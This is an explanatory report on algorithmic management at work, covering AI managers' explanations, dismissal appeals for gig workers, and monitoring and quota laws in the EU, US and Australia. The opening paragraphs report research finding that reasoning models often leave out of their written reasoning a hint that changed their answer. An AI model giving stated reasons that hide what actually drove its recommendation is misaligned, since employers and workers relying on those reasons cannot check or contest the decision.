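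An AI manager built on a language model can generate fluent reasons for anything it recommends, but they may not match what produced the recommendation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. These are old models and the tasks were not managerial, so the percentages may not carry over to a current AI manager, but an employer should not assume that a model's stated reasons are complete.

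In the Andon Market dismissal, for example, a letter repeating Luna's list of reasons could have described the employee's conduct accurately and still left out the lab's prompting, which had changed the recommendation.

Employers can test whether a fact influenced a language model's recommendation by running the same file many times with and without that fact. If the model recommended dismissal in 18 of 20 runs when the file mentioned personal purchases on a company card, and in 6 of 20 when it did not, the purchases mattered, whatever reasons the model gave. The employer can run this test only if it kept the file, so it needs logs from the time of the decision, including the documents and messages the agent had, the model version, and anything the human reviewer changed. If the employer asks the agent to explain the decision a month later, it will get a newly written explanation, possibly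 from a newer model that never handled the case.

A rule the worker could have known in advance helps even more. With a rule like the one on lateness in Luna's handbook, anyone can check the dates without understanding the model. The employer also finds it harder to invent a better reason afterwards. This is the main advantage of the Platform Work Directive's requirement that platforms disclose grounds for suspension before using them.

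### Do explanations change anything?

Some critics think that individual explanations do little for workers. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argued that a right to an explanation burdens individuals, who mostly lack the time and expertise to use it, and may distract from better remedies. This objection is especially strong at work. A warehouse can truthfully tell a worker that it dismissed her because she collected 88 items an hour and the target was 100. She understands the decision, but the employer still sets the target, monitors her and decides whom to dismiss. Her explanation also cannot show whether the system dismisses older workers more often.

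Defenders reply that a worker can't appeal effectively without an explanation. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice similarly reasoned that people who don't understand the reasons for an automated decision can't make full use of their right to contest it. Workers can also pool what they each learn. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* treats the Uber and Ola cases as a prime example of workers using data rights to challenge a platform's power.

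A newer lawsuit supports this reply. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries over automated pay and ride allocation. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim, cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. WIE International commissioned the estimate, and Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). But the trip records used for the estimate came from data access requests, so each driver's individual right of access has helped to challenge a pay system that affects all of them.

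Explanations are therefore most useful when the employer has the facts wrong, as with the courier's hospital delivery. They help the warehouse worker much less, because her employer's information is correct and she needs a lower target. To get one, she will probably need a union or a law that limits how fast an employer can make people work.

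## How can a worker appeal?

The courier with the hospital delivery knows which orders the company holds against her, and she has a message from the customer that explains one of them. The appeal procedure determines whether that message gets her account back. It has to specify what she can argue, what evidence she can use, who decides, how long each side has, whether she can work or get paid in the meantime, and what she receives if she wins. It should also record corrections, because other couriers who deliver to the same hospital may have the same problem.

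A courier who can argue only that the data is wrong can't argue that closing her account is too harsh a penalty for, say, three odd deliveries in two thousand. Uber's *Seattle Deactivation Challenge Procedure Policy* (2025) invites couriers to send relevant photos, videos and documents that they have not already submitted. Such evidence is better suited to correcting a factual mistake than to disputing the penalty when the courier accepts the facts.

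### The Directive and the ILO convention

Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive lets platform workers ask for a review of a decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must send a precise written reply, with reasons, within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future and, if necessary, change the system or stop using it.

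The European Union drafted the deadlines badly. The correction is due within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", not of the request for a review. If "the decision" means the original one, a courier who asks for a review on day five could get her reply on day 19, after the deadline for correcting the mistake. A court might instead read it as the outcome of the review.

A larger gap is that the duty to correct applies only to decisions that infringe a right. An honest mistake about a hospital's address does not obviously infringe one, so the courier may have to rely on a right from another source, such as her contract or the GDPR's rules on inaccurate data.

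Article 11 also doesn't require the reviewer to be independent, so the manager who suspended the courier could review the suspension. Article 18 separately requires governments to give workers access to "timely, effective and impartial" dispute resolution. The courier can therefore expect impartiality only once the dispute leaves the company.

The ILO's Convention No. 193 is looser still. If an automated system generates a decision to suspend a worker's account, end their work or withhold their pay, Article 15 entitles the worker to a review "as appropriate", and platforms must have "appropriate human involvement". A government could meet this standard with an independent panel, or perhaps with a clerk who reads each complaint only briefly. Negotiators had planned a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance, but they ran out of time, according to Human Rights Watch. The convention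 passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and Britain abstained, so neither seems likely to ratify it soon.

Croatia put a similar right into its Labour Act before the EU adopted the Directive. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management* (2024) reports that the Act requires a platform that employs workers to appoint an authorised person to review automated decisions when a worker asks. This person has the power to decide, but the employer chooses them. The Act also presumes that many platform workers are employees, but not those who earn less than 60% of the minimum wage over a quarter (about €1,300 in early 2024). A courier who earns less than that may therefore have no right to a review. The Directive has no such threshold, so Croatia had to widen this part of its law to comply.

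### Independent reviewers in Washington State and Australia

Seattle's ordinance for delivery couriers and other app-based workers took effect in January 2025. Companies may deactivate workers only under rules reasonably related to safe and efficient operations, and in most cases must give notice first and share the records behind the decision. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the worker has 90 days to challenge the decision within the company, and can sue once the company replies or 14 days have passed. Until the end of May 2027, the city may investigate only whether the company followed the procedure, so a worker whose company followed it but made an unreasonable decision must bring her own lawsuit.

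Ride-hailing drivers in Washington State have a more independent procedure. Under the agreement with Uber, the company and the drivers' representatives first try to settle the case informally within 30 days. If they can't settle it, Uber must show just cause, meaning a fair and sufficient reason for the deactivation (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*). A panel that includes a neutral member both sides have accepted then makes a binding decision and can award back pay.

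However, drivers can't use this procedure if the company deactivated them over alleged assault, harassment, discrimination or deliberate fraud. Companies have good reason to act quickly on such allegations, but they can suspend the driver first and still allow an appeal afterwards. An appeal is especially important in these cases because a false accusation of assault does more damage than a mistaken finding about an expired licence.

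Australia gives the decision to the Fair Work Commission, a public tribunal independent of the platform. Since 26 February 2025 it has heard claims of unfair deactivation from "employee-like" workers, who are self-employed but have limited bargaining power or independence. They must normally have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months and apply within 21 days. Some claims end before the Commission considers whether the deactivation was fair. One Uber driver lost because the company had closed his account in 2020, before the law applied (Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026)). Another applicant left the form incomplete and didn't pay the fee (Fair Work Mate's *Application by Simarjot Kaur* (2026)).

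The tribunal's record on ordinary employees suggests what platform workers can expect. The Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* counts 4,841 unfair dismissal applications in three months. Another 4,030 cases ended in that period without a decision, presumably mostly because the two sides settled. The Commission found 33 dismissals unfair and ordered reinstatement in six. Cases that reached a judgment took 110.5 days on average. If deactivation claims follow this pattern, workers will wait a long time for an independent decision, and few will get their accounts back by order of the tribunal.

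### How often appeals succeed

Figures on appeals are scarce, and most come from organisations with a stake in the results. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) studies an earlier Seattle scheme, in which the Drivers Union helped ride-hailing drivers challenge deactivations. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports the study's main results. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) gives two sets of figures for New York that seem to contradict each other. *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, 2026) gives the Seattle regulator's first results.

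| Where the figures come from | Result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle's Drivers Union scheme, 1,420 cases, 2021 to 2023 | About 80% of drivers with the union's help got back on the apps, after a median suspension of 111 days | Leaves out drivers who went straight to the company, including any who won quickly |
| New York Taxi Workers Alliance, survey of 341 deactivated drivers | Of 154 Uber drivers who appealed, 95% were still locked out | Drivers who had won had less reason to answer |
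| Independent Drivers Guild, New York | 90% of cases opened in a year ended in reinstatement, more than 4,000 in all | Uber partly funds the guild, and drivers accused of theft or assault can't use its appeals panel |
| Seattle Office of Labor Standards, January 2025 to March 2026 | 249 enquiries, more than 30 workers reactivated, more than 20 procedures rerun | Many people who enquired may not have had a case, and the office can't yet judge whether a deactivation was justified |
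| Uber, New York, first half of 2025 | Fewer than 2% of drivers permanently deactivated | Leaves out temporary suspensions |

Both New York reversal rates could be accurate. If 1,000 drivers appeal and 900 succeed, a survey that mostly reaches people who are still locked out will find very few who won.

*FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites the Seattle study as showing that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal, but that figure applies to drivers who had the union's help. More than half the cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence. A driver who renews a licence gets back on the app even though the company was right to suspend them, so the 80% doesn't mean that four in five decisions were wrong. About 44% of the cases concerned safety, and the reversal rate for those would be much more informative.

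None of these figures shows how many workers never appeal. Seattle now requires companies to send it aggregated data every quarter, which may eventually provide that number.

### Pay and access during the wait

A courier who averages €90 a day and waits 14 days for a reply loses €1,260, even if the company then admits its mistake. A 30-day wait costs her €2,700, and a 111-day wait, the median in Seattle, would cost her €9,990. An advocacy group surveyed 727 deactivated American drivers, and close to two-thirds had fallen behind on bills, according to Futurism.

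Anwar Abdella, a Seattle driver, waited even longer, about 11 months, and needed the union's help to get his Uber account back. He told Yoon-Hendricks that two drunk passengers had attacked him after one of them vomited in his car. He drove off and left them at the roadside, and they called the police. The police soon dropped the case, but Uber had already deactivated him. While he waited, he drove for Lyft, which he compared to working part time.

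The simplest remedy is back pay for workers who win. Washington's drivers can recover their average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before the deactivation, with 12% interest, or a fixed $200 a day if the platform doesn't supply or accept the earnings figures. Union staff used to spend hours per case on the calculation, copying earnings from screenshots into spreadsheets. FareShare, a tool that Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built with the union, cut the time to produce the report itself from two or three hours to two minutes. The platforms' security warnings put off some drivers who tried to connect their accounts.

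Back pay arrives after the rent is due, however. A government could instead stop companies from suspending workers until a review is complete, or make them pay workers while they are suspended. For a 14-day review, the effects would be as follows:

| Rule | Courier who did nothing wrong | Courier who did what the company suspects | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay during suspension | Loses €1,260 | Loses €1,260 | Protected |
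| Back pay on success | Goes without €1,260, then gets it back | Loses €1,260 | Protected |
| Suspension only after review | Loses nothing | Earns €1,260 | Exposed for 14 days |
| Paid suspension | Loses nothing | Receives €1,260 | Protected |

Letting someone keep working during a review puts customers at serious risk if an accusation of violence is true. A ride-hailing driver who takes 15 passengers a day would carry 210 more people during a two-week review. Uber and Lyft sued New York City over a law that bars them from deactivating drivers without just cause, arguing that it would force them to keep dangerous drivers (Reuters' *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026)). But the New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024) lets companies deactivate drivers immediately when someone alleges violence, sexual harassment or fraud, so the law would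 not make them wait in those cases.

The companies have a better argument about what happens next. They would have to show just cause for a decision about a private encounter between two people, and the passenger may not want to take part. An earlier version of the bill would also have let drivers petition over deactivations from the previous six years, even though the evidence may be gone. A fair standard of proof and a time limit would address much of this. A federal judge has temporarily blocked the law, according to Reason's *NYC law could force Uber and Lyft to keep dangerous drivers* (2026), and unions have asked an appeals court to restore it. In a separate case, Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing over the city's rules for delivery workers (Lebowitz, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*, 2026).

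Paid suspension protects both customers and innocent workers, but its main drawback is cost. Suppose a platform suspends 100 couriers for 14 days and half of them did nothing wrong. Back pay for the innocent half would cost €63,000, while paying all 100 during the suspension would cost €126,000. The extra €63,000 would go to couriers who did what the platform suspected, which many people would find hard to accept. But paid suspension gives the platform a reason to finish every review quickly, while back pay gives it that reason only in cases it expects to lose.

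The best rule probably depends on the accusation. A company should immediately suspend someone accused of violence, pay them their average earnings for a limited period and decide the case within days. If the complaint is about low ratings or late deliveries, a courier should keep working until somebody has reviewed it. Suspected fraud falls in between, and the company could ask for a photo at each doorstep instead of closing the account.

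### Losses without a decision to appeal

All these procedures depend on the worker being able to identify a decision, but many harms build up gradually. In 2020 the labour court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory. IPS Journal reports that riders who cancelled a booked session too late could fall in the ranking and lose access to the best future slots. The system treated all late cancellations alike, even when the rider was ill or on strike.

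Suppose a rider falls ill one Friday, drops in the ranking and then finds the busiest evening session full every week. If that costs her €40 a week, she has lost €1,040 after six months, nearly as much as the courier with a two-week suspension. Nobody suspended her or sent her a notice, and she may not know that her ranking caused the loss, because a full session looks the same whatever the reason. She could ask for a review, since the Directive's definition of an automated decision is broad enough to include access to work, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

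Trade unions brought the Bologna case. Group complaints suit this kind of harm because a union can compare the bookings of riders who went on strike with those of riders who didn't. Article 19 of the Directive requires governments to let workers' representatives and other organisations with a legitimate interest bring proceedings on workers' behalf. Under Article 10, platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must change the system or stop using it if necessary. But a rider could lose Friday evening work for two years before an evaluation, and the platform runs the evaluation itself, so group complaints would still be necessary.

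A company can use a record of successful appeals to find the cause of repeated errors. If 30 of the 40 appeals that couriers won in March concern the same hospital, the company has the wrong location for its entrance. The Seattle researchers found that apps deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that drivers of colour got their accounts back more often. They concluded that companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. Lyft called the method flawed because the study left out other ways of requesting a review. An independent auditor with Lyft's full records could settle that dispute.

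### When an AI system answers the appeal

Some drivers already have to argue with a chatbot. *Driven Out By AI*, the Action Center on Race and the Economy's report on the survey of 727 drivers, describes these drivers as stuck in "chatbot hell". The group campaigns against deactivations, so its survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens.

An AI agent could still settle many appeals faster than a person. In Seattle, companies suspended drivers for sending a scanned copy of a document instead of the original. An agent could ask for the right document, check it and reopen the account within minutes, at any hour. It could also do this in the driver's own language, which would help the immigrant drivers who struggled with the existing channels.

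An agent is much less useful if it can consult only the record the worker disputes. It would look up the hospital order, see that the courier's phone was 350 metres from the address, and confirm the suspension. If she appealed again, it would probably give the same answer in different words. A human reviewer limited to the same record would do no better.

A sensible compromise is to let an agent grant appeals but not refuse them. The courier with a valid document gets back to work immediately, and anyone the agent can't help goes to a person who did not make the first decision. Fraudsters would try to exploit this with fake documents, so the company would need to check a sample of the approvals and have people decide appeals that involve accusations of violence. The Directive arguably requires something similar. Article 11 is titled "Human review", although its text only requires the platform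 to reply. But a refusal that keeps an account closed looks very much like a decision that Article 10 reserves for a human.

Workers also use AI to write their claims. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims* reports that more people are bringing dismissal claims to Australia's Fair Work Commission without a lawyer, often with AI-generated material. It quotes a Commission official who calls the growth in the Commission's workload "unsustainable". In early 2026 the Commission processed 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. AI makes it easier for workers to complain, which is welcome, but it can lengthen the wait for everyone. A short form with fields for the date, the disputed fact and the evidence would probably help both sides more than a long legal argument.

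## How closely may software watch workers, and how fast may it drive them?

The warehouse worker who collected 88 items an hour against a target of 100 would gain little from an appeal, because she objects to the target, not the count. She may also object to carrying a scanner that reports every minute she spends away from the shelves. Whether she has a case depends on what the law lets employers record and how fast it lets them make people work.

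### From a scan to a warning

Each time a warehouse worker scans an item, her scanner sends the time to the warehouse's software. The number of scans in an hour is her rate, and the gaps between scans show when she wasn't collecting anything. If she scans one item at 10:02 and the next at 10:19, the software records 17 idle minutes, but the scans alone don't show whether she was in the toilet, waiting for a jammed conveyor or chatting. The employer sets a target for the rate and a limit on the gaps, and the software flags anyone who falls below the target or exceeds the limit.

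Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented example. Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024) reports that workers who missed their rate could get a write-up or "a verbal coaching". SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* describes a worker Amazon wrote up for missing the rate by one point, although she didn't know what the rate was.

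Amazon calls gaps in a worker's recorded activity "time off task". According to company documents that the news site Motherboard published in 2022, an older policy allowed Amazon to give a worker a written warning for 30 minutes of it in one day, and to dismiss a worker for two hours in one day or for 30 minutes on three days within a year. Amazon says the measure mainly helps it find faulty equipment, and that since 2021 it has averaged the figure over a longer period.

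The company also denies that it has fixed quotas. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws* (2024), the company says it compares workers with their peers and adjusts its expectations to account for experience and safety. This can help workers because, unlike a fixed quota, a comparison with peers allows for problems that slow everybody down, such as a delivery of awkward boxes.

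But comparing workers with each other can also push the pace up indefinitely. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest five of its 100 pickers each month, and the cut-off is 90 items an hour. If everybody speeds up by 10%, the cut-off becomes 99, and the warehouse still warns five people. Nobody can know the target in advance, because it depends on how fast the others work.

### What employers may not record

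The strictest limits cover platform work. Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect any data while workers are neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not use these systems to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union, to infer traits such as ethnicity, health or religion, or to identify a worker by searching a database of faces or fingerprints. These bans apply even if the worker consents.

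Most countries are late in passing the national laws that enact these bans. The day before the December deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) puts the final number at four. A courier in Turin should therefore already have these protections, while one in Lyon must rely on the GDPR's general rule that employers may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose.

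The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions, already in force, covers all employers in the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban applies from recruitment to dismissal but doesn't protect customers. A call centre may therefore analyse a caller's anger, but must ensure that the software doesn't assess the employee's emotions. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* lists examples from the European Commission's guidelines, including supermarket cameras that track whether staff look happy and software that infers the mood in a video meeting.

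The Act makes exceptions to the ban for medical and safety reasons, and the guidelines also allow emotion recognition for personal training if the employer keeps the results from human resources staff. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software that infers mood from the wording of emails is probably not banned.

California's AB 1883 is broader on this point. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, whatever data the tool uses. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes this rule more narrowly, as a ban on using biometric data to predict emotions. Employers also may not use such a tool to collect neural data, which are measurements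 of brain or nerve activity, such as the signals from a headband that records brain waves.

Legislators removed much else from the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that earlier versions restricted facial recognition, analysis of how people walk, and inferences about religion, disability or activities that labour law protects. An amendment also removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. But the statute still refers to penalties that an employee "may recover", and lawyers will probably argue about what that phrase means. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the ban on emotion recognition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

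The law may also fail to cover one of the practices that prompted it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described webcams that use eye movements and facial expressions to judge whether employees are paying attention. Attention isn't obviously an emotion, so an employer could argue that judging attention this way remains legal.

AB 1331, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day, 30 September 2026, was narrowed even more. An earlier version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, covered locker rooms, changing areas, breakrooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, and barred employers from recording how often workers used them. In the final text, given in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), the ban on watching workers applies only in bathrooms. Employees may usually leave tracking devices outside, but the employer may still check when they enter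 and leave, so a warehouse can time a worker's visit and add the minutes to her time off task.

Both statutes cover employees but not independent contractors. Neither gives a starting date, so both should take effect on 1 January 2027, the default for new California laws according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

| Practice | EU platforms, under the Directive | Other EU employers, under the AI Act's ban | California employers, under AB 1883 and AB 1331 |
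|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring anger from a worker's voice | Banned | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Inferring mood from written messages | Banned | Probably not covered | Banned if the tool uses AI |
| Reading private conversations | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tracking location after work | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
| Predicting who will join a union | Banned | Not covered | Not covered |
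| Timing toilet visits | Not specifically covered | Not covered | Allowed |

A practice that is "not covered" may still be illegal. The GDPR restricts most of these practices in Europe, and American federal labour law limits spying on union organisers. But a worker who relies on such general rules usually has to persuade a regulator or court that the employer went too far, which a specific ban would make unnecessary. None of these California bans would have stopped Luna from checking shop footage for an employee looking at a phone.

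### Headsets, training data and AI scores

Burger King has given staff a headset assistant called Patty, which can detect phrases associated with friendliness. The company says it uses this for coaching, according to TechFeed. If Patty only counts how often someone says "please", it probably doesn't infer an emotion under either law. If it used phrases and tone of voice to judge that an employee was irritable, it probably would. Employees may not notice much difference, since in both cases they have to sound cheerful while software monitors them.

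Some employers now record staff to teach AI agents their work. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes as training data. Meta said it would not use the data to assess performance. That promise matters because the same recording could show who was slow or took long breaks. The recording can also pick up private messages and customers' details, and the workers recorded may be helping to train their replacements. California's new laws don't address any of this. A fair rule would require the employer to limit recording to named programs, let staff pause it, and keep managers from seeing the data.

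Employers also measure how much staff use AI. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Julia Liuson, a Microsoft executive, had told managers to consider employees' use of AI when assessing performance. An employer that has paid for useful tools may reasonably want people to learn them. But a count of prompts measures skill poorly and is easy to inflate. An employee who solves a problem in ten minutes without AI would score lower than one who spends an hour asking an agent to rewrite emails.

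Agents also create a record of their supervisors. When the insurance claims handler approves a payment that an agent proposed, the log records how long the file was open, what the handler changed and what instructions they typed. The employer needs this log to explain decisions and check whether anyone really reviewed them. But if the employer also uses it to rank handlers by approvals per hour, handlers have a reason to approve payments without reading the files. Employers should therefore use these logs to check for errors and not for speed targets.

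### Does monitoring work, and does it hurt people?

The best summary of the research is *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022), which combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The average correlation was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with stress was 0.11, which means monitoring accounted for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively, which fits Schlund and Zitek's finding that people resist less when monitoring is meant to help them improve.

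An average of zero can hide benefits in some workplaces and damage in others. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions by waiters. The software looked for specific misconduct in records the restaurants already kept, and did not time toilet breaks. Theft fell by about 22%, though this saved only about $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because waiters who could no longer steal put more effort into selling.

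The evidence on turnover is weaker. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's hourly workforce turned over at about 150% a year before the pandemic. But warehouse work is tiring, and people may leave for better pay or a shorter commute, so that figure can't show how many left because of monitoring.

The most detailed evidence on injuries also concerns Amazon. In December 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also described an internal Amazon study that linked faster work to more injuries, and said the company had rejected the study's recommendation to relax discipline for slow work. Amazon called the report wrong and misleading, and said a later internal review had found the study's conclusions invalid.

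The comparison alone doesn't prove that rates cause injuries, because companies differ in their layouts, goods and record-keeping as well as their pace, and because the committee's chair, Bernie Sanders, was a prominent critic of Amazon. But the link is physically plausible, since somebody who lifts boxes faster has less time to recover between lifts, and the internal study suggests that some of Amazon's own staff believed rates cause injuries.

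### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons for some monitoring. A warehouse needs to track its forklifts so that they don't hit anyone. A shop that loses stock may suspect all its staff unless it has records that point to the thief. Accurate counts can also protect good workers, because a picker who does more than anyone else can prove it to a manager who prefers somebody else. Such counts would probably appeal to the Alibaba workers who thought that a machine distributed tasks more fairly than a person did.

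Targets have a similar defence. Without them, a supervisor might judge who is slow by impression, which could depend on a worker's age or accent. Customers also expect their parcels on time, so someone has to plan how much work a shift can do. These arguments justify counting output over a day or week, but not recording every minute. A firm can also reward output without punishing everyone who misses a target.

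### Disclose the quota, cap it or assess the risk

California's AB 701, in force since 2022, was the first American law on warehouse quotas. It requires large warehouses to give employees written notice of their quotas and of any discipline for missing them, as the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) explains. The law also bans quotas that prevent employees from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, by Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues, lists similar laws in New York, Minnesota, Washington, Oregon and, since July 2026, Connecticut. Rhode Island's takes effect in January 2027.

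Arithmetic can show whether a quota complies with the rule about breaks. Suppose a picker works eight paid hours, takes two ten-minute breaks and makes two trips to the toilet of eight minutes each, including the walk. That leaves 7.4 hours, in which she can collect 740 items if her safe speed is 100 an hour. A quota of 800 would require 108 an hour, so she could meet it only by skipping breaks or working at an unsafe speed. The calculation depends on agreeing on a safe speed, which is difficult.

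In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon for 59,017 violations at two warehouses and fined it $100 for each. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports 46,697 violations at one warehouse and 12,320 at the other. The $5,901,700 total was the largest fine under the law up to then, according to the Sun Journal. It equaled less than two hours of Amazon's 2023 profit of about $30 billion.

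The Commissioner cited Amazon for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas, although the headline of ABC News' *California fines Amazon nearly $6M, alleging illegal work quotas at 2 warehouses* suggests that the Commissioner found the quotas too high. Amazon could have complied by telling workers their quotas in writing, without lowering any. It appealed, and the appeal was still awaiting a hearing in 2024, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*.

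Washington's first citations, against the supermarket chain Safeway, dealt more directly with pace. Inspectors found that a distribution centre in Auburn often tracked workers' breaks and movements to the minute and changed its quotas during the day. The quotas left no time to use the toilet outside scheduled breaks, and produce workers had to load heavy goods by hand at a hazardous speed. The fines totalled $26,700, and Safeway appealed them, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025).

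Connecticut's law defines ranking workers against one another as a quota, which Amazon argues it isn't, and bans quotas based solely on ranking. It also bans quotas that measure total output over less than a full working day, so a picker who loses half an hour to a sore back can catch up later that day. Workers can request 90 days of their own speed data and their colleagues' combined data, and can sue, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Attention Connecticut Warehouse Employers*. These limits are new, and an employer could try to avoid the ban on ranking by combining ranking with a very low fixed target.

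None of these laws caps the number of items an hour. A single cap would make little sense, because collecting 100 paperbacks is much easier than collecting 100 bags of dog food, but a cap could depend on the load. NIOSH, the American research agency for workplace safety, publishes a formula for the recommended weight limit, which starts at 23 kilograms and is reduced for awkward postures and frequent lifting. For someone who lifts in an ideal posture for most of a day, the limit is about 17 kilograms at one lift a minute and about 8 kilograms at five. Such a formula would give inspectors a definite number for lifting, but it wouldn't help a call centre worker with 12 seconds between calls.

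New South Wales has imposed a broader duty than the American quota laws, one that covers offices and hospitals as well as warehouses. On 12 February 2026 its Parliament passed a law on digital work systems. The law defines these as algorithms, artificial intelligence, automation or online platforms. The bill's text requires a business to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that work allocated by such a system doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk (NSW Parliament). The business must consider whether the system creates excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or monitoring, or leads to discrimination (Rose 2026, *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations*).

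Its most disputed part lets union officials with entry permits inspect a system when they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, according to SafeWork NSW, the state regulator. The Business Council of Australia called the access "intrusive", according to Mondaq's *Michael Byrnes is quoted in the article The legal implications*. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety argued that fatigue and psychological injury are the same risks whether a person or a machine assigns the task.

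The Institute is right about the injuries, and Australian employers already had a general duty to prevent them. But although an inspector can question a supervisor who sets an unreasonable pace, they may be unable to detect one set by software without access to that software. Confidentiality is also a valid concern, but guidelines could address it by limiting inspection to the settings that affect workload. The law had no enforcement record by June 2026 because only the power to write those guidelines had taken effect, and the duties could begin no sooner than a month after the guidelines were published.

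Europe's Directive similarly requires platforms to assess the psychosocial and ergonomic risks of their automated systems, according to CMS's *From gig to guarantee*. This requirement protects only platform workers who count as employees.

| Rule | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the quota | Is cheap to follow and easy to prove | Allows an exhausting quota if it is in writing |
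| Cap the quota | Gives workers and inspectors a clear limit | Needs a different number for each kind of work |
| Assess workload as a health risk | Covers any job and any software | Depends on vague words and skilled inspectors |

Disclosure is the best place to start, because nobody can challenge a pace they don't know about. But it does little alone, as the Amazon fine illustrates. The duty to assess risk is more promising for most jobs, if employers must base the assessment on evidence such as injury records and missed breaks. Caps suit heavy, repetitive lifting, where researchers have measured how much a body can take.

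### Two cases

A proportionality test helps decide whether a kind of monitoring is justified. Monitoring passes if it serves a real and legitimate aim of the employer, nothing less intrusive would do, and the benefit outweighs the harm to the worker. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered similar questions about an employer that had read an employee's private messages, as well as whether the employee had received proper warning.

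A distribution centre that times toilet visits to the minute, as Safeway's often did, has a legitimate aim in getting food to shops on time. Timing the visits does little to further that aim, because a day's total already shows whether somebody did the work, and a manager who notices that an employee is missing for an hour can ask why. The timing does considerable harm, especially to people who are pregnant or have a bowel condition. They may stop drinking water to protect their rate, or have to explain their health to a supervisor. The practice therefore fails the test, although AB 1331 would allow it in California.

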